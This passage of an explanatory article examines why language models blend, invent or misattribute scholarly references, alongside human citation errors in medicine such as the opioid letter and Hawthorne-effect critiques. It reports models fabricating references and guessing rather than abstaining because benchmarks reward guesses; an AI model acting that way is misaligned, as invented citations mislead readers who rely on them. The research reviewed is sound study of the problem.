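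The accuracy of the year was almost uncorrelated with citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was popular rather than recalling the year of the particular paper. A simpler explanation is that the model was influenced by the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023 to show the required format. In all four of the faulty records that Niimi examines in detail, the model gave 2023 for a paper published between 2020 and 2022.

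Two of those four also have the wrong first author. In one, for a paper on self-supervised learning, GPT-4.1 replaced all seven authors with five other names. The other is for a paper on Switch Transformers, a type of language model, by William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer. GPT-4.1 made Shazeer the first author, dropped the other two and added four different names. Shazeer also co-wrote the famous paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, so this could be another case of credit moving to a better-known name, though it is only one record.

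These results come from one model, one field and 100 records. Banning explanations probably increased the number of errors, because the model couldn't add a warning or indicate that it had no suitable paper to cite.

### A model's blend beside Salton's

The closest counterpart to the Salton phantom is a record that GPT-4.1 produced on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating realistic images. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced the method in 2014 and published another article on it in 2020 with almost the same title.

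| | Real, 2014 | Real, 2020 | GPT-4.1's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative adversarial nets | Generative adversarial networks | Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives |
| Published in | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* | *Communications of the ACM* | *Communications of the ACM* |
| Volume and pages | – | 63(11), 139–144 | 66(2), 84–96 |
| Year | 2014 | 2020 | 2023 |

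GPT-4.1 combined the title of the first paper with the journal of the second, just as some people combined the title of one Salton article with the journal of another. Niimi thinks the subtitle reflects the wording of survey papers on the same method. It is also the subtitle of a well-known 2013 paper, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, is the last author in GPT-4.1's record.

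Niimi counts the author list as correct, but the list omits Aaron Courville, who appears in Niimi's own bibliography as an author of the 2020 article. The version of the real record that Niimi used for comparison also omits him.

GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and the volume number that matches it. *Communications of the ACM* numbers its volumes by year, so if volume 63 is from 2020, volume 66 is from 2023. GPT-4.1 did the same for Switch Transformers, which it placed in the 2023 volume of a conference series, although the paper had appeared in a journal in 2022.

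Blends can also draw on less similar works. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 returned one titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Its title starts like that of a real 2005 article, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis". The journal is also real, and the first two surnames, Chitturi and Raghunathan, appear together on a 2007 marketing paper on a different subject, but the initials are wrong.

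### Recall with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch's test of search-enabled models is much larger than Niimi's and also shows which details models get wrong. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records, to write references to 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors.

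| Detail | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Very recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 97.0% | 89.6% | 79.8% |
| All authors' surnames | 87.4% | 77.0% | 68.2% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

As in Niimi's study, models got the first author right more often than the full author list. But the prompt already contained the title and first author, so the models only had to copy them. The other details are more informative. Unlike in Niimi's study, years were clearly more accurate for popular papers than for little-cited ones, which supports the view that Niimi's prompt caused the odd result.

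These models omitted 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. Only 1.0% were real details from the wrong paper or the wrong version of the right one, which is this study's closest measure of blending. Blending may be more common without web search, as in Niimi's study, but nobody appears to have tested models with and without search on the same papers.

### Model size and training frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to give ten references on each of 24 topics without looking anything up. An automated service checked the 8,913 references the models gave, and another model judged whether they were relevant. To estimate how often each topic appeared in the training data, the team counted the works on it in OpenAlex. The counts ranged from 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million for climate change.

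For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the team fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A quality of 1 means every reference is accurate and relevant. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. With a million works, these values rise to 0.25 and 0.81.

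In this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency another 18%. Neither figure proves cause and effect, because models of different sizes may differ in training data and methods.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Niimi's figures of 90 and 1,248 citations therefore apply at most to GPT-4.1, and a larger or smaller model would probably have different ones.

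Even the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, the rarest topic. Weak recall may not be the only reason, since finding ten relevant references is harder when OpenAlex lists only 32 works on the topic.

The smallest models hardly blended records at all, because a model must have learned something about two papers to blend them. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, gave nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3, with 8 billion weights, used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" turned up in all 24 topics.

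Smith co-founded the company that runs the checking service, which is a conflict of interest. The rest of the team compared the service's results with human judgements of 288 references and found that it never accepted an invented reference, but missed some real papers cited with incorrect details. Any bias from the service should therefore make models look worse.

### Copyists' errors and models' errors

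People who copy a reference often get a digit wrong, while models also lose or replace co-authors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 310 references in which the first author was right but the full author list didn't match. About a third left authors out, 17% added authors, and 23% had substantially different names. The remaining 27% differed only in formatting, such as accents.

The contrast with people is less certain than it looks, because the largest collections of human misprints recorded only volumes, pages and years, not authors' names. When Mohta checked whole references in the surgery journal, most of the errors were in authors' names. Models may differ from people in the size of their errors. Someone copying a reference can see the author list and may misspell a name, but GPT-4.1 could give the right title with almost entirely the wrong authors.

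Models' errors are also more consistent with one another than people's copying errors. Someone who types 118 for 1181 has no reason to change anything else, so the wrong page conflicts with the volume and year. GPT-4.1 changed both the year and volume of the Goodfellow article, and the result looks consistent. When Rao and Callison-Burch's models gave the wrong year, the journal or conference was also wrong 87% of the time.

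A person writing references from memory is a better comparison for a language model than a person copying them, but no study appears to have asked scholars to do this and scored each detail. Such a study would show whether people, like language models, remember first authors better than co-authors and forget page numbers first.

### Whether blending has the same cause

In both the Salton and Goodfellow cases, a famous author had published two similar works, and the blend of them looks like a plausible paper. The similarity between these well-known works explains both blends better than slight familiarity with them does, since Salton's colleagues knew his work well and the Goodfellow article had 19,612 citations. The process that turns similarity into a blend could still differ between the two cases.

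Niimi compares the model's error with the behavior of a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory. The network stores each pattern as a low point in a landscape. Given part of a pattern, it moves downhill to the nearest low point and recovers the rest. If two patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into one that matches neither. Other researchers have shown that attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens in a text to one another, is mathematically equivalent to a modern version of this network.

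Niimi calls this "a conceptual analogy" and doesn't claim to have shown that it happens in GPT-4.1. The equivalence concerns tokens in the text the model is processing, whereas a reference recalled from training has to come from its weights. Smith and colleagues suggest a related idea, that models store more facts than they can keep separate, so facts overlap and rarer ones are lost to interference. Their results are consistent with this, but they caution that other explanations could fit equally well.

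Next-token prediction may be enough to explain the blend. Once GPT-4.1 had written "Generative Adversarial Nets", it could end the title or add a colon and a subtitle, as many academic titles do. After the colon, "A Review and New Perspectives" was a familiar continuation. The blend would require only two records that share an opening and a chance of switching between them, not a merged memory. Salton's title could similarly continue in different ways after "A vector space model for", but nothing suggests that people recall titles one token at a time.

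A scholar may also remember reading the *Communications* article in a particular library, and that memory can correct a false guess about its title. A model lacks this kind of memory because training it to predict text doesn't give it a separate record of where it encountered each passage. It learns who wrote a paper the same way it learns any other fact, so a model that never learned an author is failing at a different task from a person who forgets a source, even if both then guess something plausible.

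An experiment could compare people and a model directly by teaching both the same invented references. Some references would closely resemble one another and others wouldn't, and each would appear a set number of times. If similarity causes blending in both, similar pairs should produce more blends than dissimilar pairs that appeared equally often. The Salton phantom would be a poor test, because a model that produced it might only be repeating a paper that cites it.

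## Why models name an author when they do not know

A blended reference draws on works the model has partly learned, but models also name authors and papers when they have learned nothing that could answer the question. A scholar with no source for a claim usually leaves the reference out, whereas a model often supplies one if asked.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title. The dissertation is from 2001, but ChatGPT dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT.

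### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to facts that rarely appear in the training text. Suppose the text contains N statements about who wrote something, and S of them concern works that come up only once. The once-seen share, which they call the singleton rate, is

s = S/N

This share is also an estimate of how much is missing from the text, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the statements concern works that come up only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern works that haven't come up yet. A model may memorise the works it saw once, but it has nothing to recall about the missing ones, so if it names an author for one of them, the name will almost always be wrong.

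Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error rate is the share of answers that name a wrong author when questions about each work come up as often as the work does in the training text. E is the number of wrong authors the model could name for a work, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in that text.

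For example, with 100 million statements, a once-seen share of 20% and 10,000 possible wrong authors, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0002 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18.5% if δ is zero. With a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to 8.2%. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with δ = 0 can keep its error rate close to s, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

The term δ matters because a model that always answers "I don't know" never names a wrong author. For all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their combined probability under the model and their actual share of the training text. If the text names an author 90% of the time, a model that always abstains has a δ of 0.9, and the bound falls below zero. Next-token training keeps δ small, because when δ is large, scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the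 model's predictions.

The bound therefore applies to a model that has just finished next-token training. Developers can then train it to abstain, which raises δ, so the bound no longer guarantees errors.

The proof also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes and that each work's author is picked at random from equally likely candidates. Mistakes in the text would add errors. But a work's subject and style give clues to its author, as the tests by Desai and colleagues showed, so a model can do somewhat better on authorship than the bound suggests. An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has a similar weakness. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of it gives no useful bound for a large enough training text unless the unseen facts also meet a regularity condition, roughly that none is much more likely than the rest.

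The bound is less informative about requests for references on a topic, because the model can choose which papers to name. It could name only papers that appear thousands of times in its training text, and models do tend to name these. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. About 90% of the suggestions that existed were among the most-cited 10% in their field. But only 40–50% of the suggestions existed, and rare facts can't fully explain this, because the model could have named fewer papers.

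### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so even a 1% chance makes a guess worthwhile.

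Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 authorship questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four more right and scores 64, but makes 36 false attributions. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the second model higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with made-up details. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring rules that penalise wrong answers.

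This shows that guessing is the best strategy for a high score, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks, since developers also train models on human judgements and on examples of abstaining.

Training with search tools may also have made models cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 and 2026 in the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and the number of fabricated references per response rose in all four pairs of models, several-fold in three of them. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that reinforcement learning had rewarded models for citing sources they retrieved, and that they kept citing when they had no search tool, but it does not test this directly.

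In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put the same questions to ten models with and without asking for references. The 3,030 responses to questions that didn't ask for references contained no formal citations, and Naser concludes that the prompt causes models to invent them. But the study counted a passage as a citation only if it had at least two identifying details, such as an author with a year and a journal name, so it would have missed a model that merely credited an idea to the wrong person.

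When nobody asks for a source, then, these models behave much like a scholar who leaves the reference out. Once someone does ask, they behave differently from the scholar. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), Claude Sonnet supplied five references for each of 144 claims, and 38% of the references matched real works. When the prompt restricted the publication dates, the model still supplied five per claim, but only 12% matched, and the share classed as fabricated rose from 16% to 35%. An automatic check could not determine whether the remaining references were real.

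### Familiar names inside the model

A model that abstains only when it lacks an answer needs some internal sign of what it knows. Researchers have looked for this sign in the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to occur with a particular kind of content. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few patterns in a very large set.

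Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. The film *12 Angry Men* activated a known-name feature, while the invented "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature.

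The team then altered these features in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. Changing the weights so the model could no longer produce this feature made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss.

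Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a version of Gemma trained only to predict text. The same features affected the chat version, so the researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to use an existing sign of familiarity when deciding whether to answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked a question, features that lead to "I can't answer" were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers strengthened its "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport instead. Weakening those features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

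The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks information about the person's work. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named the AlexNet paper, which he didn't write. Several familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known, it declined without any intervention. If this explanation is right, asking about an author whose name the model only recognizes is riskier than asking about one it doesn't recognize at all.

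These experiments show that altering a feature can change whether a model answers, but the alterations were much larger than the feature's normal variation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment and found that strongly amplifying the unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

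Che and Li also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. If Gemma relied on this feature, abstention should have risen to the level usual for unknown names. It rose only 12% of the way, again within the range of chance. The method can detect real effects, since refusals rose by 29 points when Che and Li set a different feature, one for refusing instructions, to a typical value for refused requests.

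The unknown-name feature therefore tracks familiarity and can force a refusal, but Gemma may not normally use it to decide whether to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could work differently, though Anthropic's researchers also needed changes that were large compared with normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features alone didn't make the model decline the Michael Jordan question.

A model can distinguish fake names from real ones and still answer questions about the fake ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a pattern that separated the two perfectly in one model but made refusals less likely. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the model assigned about 99% probability to starting its answer with "Nor", the beginning of the country's name. An invented answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked an internal sign that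 the name was fake.

### How often models invent or abstain

The test in which Topaz and colleagues checked whether models reproduce published fabrications was part of a larger one. They gave 26 models from eight developers up to 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference removed, and asked for the complete missing reference. None of the models could search the web. Over the 24,518 responses, the results were:

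| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Real paper, correct in every field checked | 14.9% |
| Real paper and working identifier, but wrong authors, journal or year | 16.0% |
| Real title, but no identifier leading to that paper | 12.0% |
| No paper with that title | 55.4% |
| Declined to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The worst model was Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, which invented 98.4% of its references and never gave a real title with a working identifier. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of references correct in every field, at 54.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers almost as often as Opus 4.6 but got so many authors wrong that only 19.9% of its responses were fully correct. Eleven of the 26 models were fully correct less than a tenth of the time.

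Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate of any model, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented only 13.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined often, at 14.9% of requests.

Abstaining works best when a model declines the requests it would otherwise get wrong, and it isn't clear that Opus 4.8 did this. Opus 4.6 rarely declined, yet 77.6% of its references were real papers with working identifiers, so it invented at most 22.4%. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly the hard requests, you would expect it to do much better than Opus 4.6 on the ones it answered, unless it knew less of the biomedical literature.

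The test was also unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had been fabricated, so there was no original for the models to find. Topaz and colleagues accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage, but a narrow claim may still leave few papers to choose from. They report that adjusting for the mix of passages made little difference to the results.

This difficulty may explain an apparent conflict with Queen and Zou, who found that recent models rarely invent references when given prompts from a 2023 study. According to Naser, that study asked for short literature reviews on 42 topics. A model writing a review can choose famous papers, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular reference. The five models they tested that came out in 2026 still invented references in 35.3% of responses.

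The rate of invented references also varies by topic. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders. This fits the statistical account, in which rare facts cause many of the errors.

In Naser's own test, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku was one of only two models that often declined to answer in Topaz's test, so how often it declines must depend heavily on the request. Naser's rates are probably somewhat too high, because a web search found that 8 of 75 sampled "invented" references were real.

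All ten models in Naser's test invented works more often when asked for "recent and influential" ones than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The average rates were 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are well above the 42% for the whole test, so they must cover only some of the prompts.

### What newer models do

The best figures for the newest models concern factual questions in general. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model abstains. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and abstained on most of the rest. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

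Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate of any model. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can abstain often without knowing much, so this rate is of little use unless you also know how many questions the model got right.

Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was almost the same. Developers' own results can also be hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not give the number of questions in the company's internal hallucination test.

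### The closest human cases

People also make up answers when admitting ignorance would leave them worse off. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess in multiple-choice exams and bluff in written ones, because a lucky guess can earn marks that a blank can't. But people also learn outside exams that bluffing can embarrass them, whereas developers still test models mostly with exams. Students who bluff also generally know they are bluffing, and the experiments on familiar names don't establish that a model has any equivalent awareness when it invents a reference.

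Deliberate padding is another possible parallel. A student who needs ten references and has found seven might make up three, much as Claude Sonnet kept supplying five references per claim though few were real. Nobody appears to have measured how often people do this. It was probably rare in the 2021 conference papers that Bienz and colleagues checked, which contained no phantom references, but it may be more common in student essays, which fewer people read. Unlike a student who pads a reference list, a model can invent references without intending to deceive.

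False recall under pressure to answer is a closer match to what models do. Like a model asked for a reference, the students in the experiment by Bell and colleagues had to answer even when they had forgotten the source, so they guessed based on what seemed plausible. But they had only two sources to choose from and couldn't invent a third.

Psychologists have also studied forced confabulation, in which an interviewer presses witnesses to answer questions about things that never happened. Some witnesses later remember their invented answers as real. When a model invents a reference, the reference stays in the text of the conversation and makes the model more likely to repeat it. It doesn't become a memory as the witnesses' answers did, because answering a question doesn't change the model's weights.

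## Real sources credited with claims they do not make

A model that can search can cite a page it has found instead of inventing a reference, but the page may not contain the claim the model credits to it. Scholars make this mistake too, and medical researchers have been counting such quotation errors in their own journals since 1985.

### How often medical authors misquote their sources

Researchers count quotation errors by sampling citations from published articles and comparing the claims with the cited works. They usually call an error major if the source contradicts the claim or has nothing to do with it. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) describe authors who wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error leaves the claim broadly intact,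 as when an author wrote of "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper.

Baethge and Jergas were updating their own earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The pooled rates, with 95% confidence intervals for the totals, were:

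| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 28 | 46 |
| All errors | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The 2015 analysis mostly divided errors by the number of references, whereas the 2025 update divided them by the number of quotations, meaning the places in the text where authors cite a reference. This makes the 2025 rates lower even if authors were no more careful. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors among 100 references are a rate of 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies in the new way, they got 17.0%. They also found no trend in error rates in texts published between 1984 and 2022.

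The new figure may be somewhat too low. In 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations from the number of references. If the original researchers had checked only one quotation per reference, this estimate would understate the error rate. The pooled rate is 12.7% for those 22 studies and 21.5% for the other 24. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, also counted by quotation and found a rate of 14.5%. These results suggest that between one in seven and one in five quotations in medicine are wrong in some way.

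The rate of major errors is more reliable than the rate of minor ones. Seven studies measured how well their judges agreed using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the average was 0.73. But a study that scored major and minor errors separately found a kappa of only 0.26 for minor errors.

Jergas and Baethge suspect several causes. Authors may not have read the source, or may have read into it what they wanted to find. They may add a reference to credit a colleague or satisfy a reviewer. They may rewrite a sentence and leave the old reference attached. Tracing one claim from paper to paper can rule some of these causes in or out, but counting errors can't separate them.

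### How a disputed claim became an accepted fact

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many researchers came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. To investigate how the belief spread, Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, collected 242 papers that discussed it and classified the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical (*How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg, 2009).

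The evidence was mixed from the start. Four papers from one laboratory reported β amyloid or related molecules in patients' muscle fibres, though two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. Twenty-eight patients had no affected fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. Two more papers, from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, showed that β amyloid's precursor also appears in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

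Later authors rarely cited the contrary evidence. Of 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Many authors also cited reviews instead of the data. Greenberg counted the chains of citations leading from paper to paper and found that 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group.

Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. The sevenfold figure is the better measure of growing support because a single citation can add several paths. If 50 papers cite a review that cites four data papers, those 54 citations create 200 paths from the 50 papers to the data.

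An author who cites a supportive paper for what it found has made no quotation error, even if they ignore the papers that disagree. But Greenberg also found authors who misreported their sources' findings. One study found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only in a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

One of the data papers suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting the idea that β amyloid accumulates first, and nine of them led to papers that didn't address the question.

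To see how much the selective citing mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors who made the claim also cited the contrary papers. In the simulation, five of the six contrary papers became authorities, by a measure similar to those search engines use to rank web pages.

Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally. Another researcher checked the extracted text and citations for only 17% of the papers. Some classifications are also debatable, and Greenberg concedes that one could argue over whether a "few fibres" confirms the claim.

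*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily, but cited a paper questioning the operation only twice.

### A five-sentence letter on addiction

In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Porter and Jick found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. They didn't say how long the patients took the drugs or whether anyone followed up with them after they went home.

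In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 articles that cited the letter. Eleven other letters published in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the 1980 letter rose noticeably after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Two reviewers independently judged how each article described the letter and found that 439 articles (72.2%) cited it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

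Neither percentage is a rate of quotation errors. An article could correctly cite the letter as showing that addiction was rare among hospital patients with no history of it, or could leave out the hospital because it cited the letter for some other purpose. But the two groups overlap by at least 439 + 491 − 608 = 322 articles (53%), which cited the letter as evidence that addiction is rare without mentioning the hospital. These articles gave readers no reason to doubt that the finding applied to people taking opioids for months at home.

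Some authors went much further, including one quoted by CBS News who wrote that people in pain with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". *The opioid epidemic*, a review article, describes the letter's influence but misreports its contents. It states that the four patients became addicted after leaving hospital, which isn't in the letter.

Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. This is plausible, but counting citations can't show how many doctors changed their prescribing because of them. The maker of OxyContin also misled doctors directly about the risk of addiction and in 2007 pleaded guilty to federal charges over it.

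### Critiques cited as support

Authors sometimes cite a paper as support for a claim it disputes. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is watching them. It is named after studies of workers at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, but several researchers have argued that those studies don't show it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles citing three of these critiques. Of those articles, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it.

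| Critique | Citing articles | Treat the effect as real | Cite the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul 1978 | 277 | 197 | 189 (68%) |
| Jones 1992 | 140 | 103 | 60 (43%) |
| Wickström and Bendix 2000 | 196 | 168 | 155 (79%) |

The last column includes many indirect cases. Most of the papers mention a critique while describing attempts to avoid the Hawthorne effect, which implies that the critique supports the effect without saying so. A stricter definition would give lower figures.

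Letrud and Hernes think that many of these authors had not read the critique or had not understood it. The titles fit this explanation. Jones's title, "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?", suggests doubt even to someone who reads no further, and his paper has the lowest share of citations that use it as support for the effect. Of the other two titles, one describes a statistical interpretation and the other is a question about what the original studies showed. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, though.

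The figures also can't show how many readers the critiques persuaded. A researcher who stops believing in the effect has little reason to mention it again, so articles that cite a critique come disproportionately from people who still believe in it.

### How a claim and its source come apart

When an author takes both a claim and its reference from a review or other secondary source, the claim can change. This is the same shortcut as copying a reference's details, but an error in the claim can be found only by reading the cited work.

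Writers can also drop qualifications from a work they have read. Porter and Jick's letter takes less than a minute to read, and "addiction is rare" is close to its conclusion. But that version omits "in medical patients with no history of addiction", which limits whom the finding covers. Someone writing about other kinds of patients has a motive to leave those words out, and a hurried writer may not notice that they matter.

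Writers also miscite papers because they expect them to support what they already believe. Someone who accepts the Hawthorne effect and needs a reference for it finds a paper with the term in its title and assumes that the paper supports the effect. The students Bell and colleagues tested also relied on their expectations when they guessed sources they had forgotten.

A model working from its weights could acquire all of these errors from its training text. In the articles that Letrud and Hernes collected, Wickström and Bendix's critique of the Hawthorne effect is cited 155 times in support of the effect and five times by authors who reject it. The critique itself is only one document, so a model trained on these articles could learn to cite it for the wrong side. Retrieval should help because it can give the model the critique's own text.

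### Whether cited web pages support medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. They had described an earlier version of the test in a preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In that version, GPT-4 wrote a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answered it and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into separate statements and compared every statement with every source. The team calculated two scores:

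statement support = statements that at least one source supports / all statements

response support = answers with every statement supported / all answers

To check GPT-4's judgement, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

In the 2025 results, between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. The high end of this range partly reflects invented links, since models without web access gave working links only 40–70% of the time in the preprint. GPT-4o with web search is therefore the better test of quotation errors. About 30% of its statements had no support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

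The unsupported statements seem to have clustered in certain answers. In a sample that a doctor checked for the preprint, answers averaged between four and five statements. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only about one answer in five would be fully supported, but slightly more than half were. Searches that sometimes returned the wrong pages for a whole question would produce this clustering, although some questions may be harder to source.

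Shin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than GPT-4o. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all with web search, to write 270 reviews on cardiology topics, and compared the 8,050 references with PubMed. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had problems, as did 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the errors were complete fabrications.

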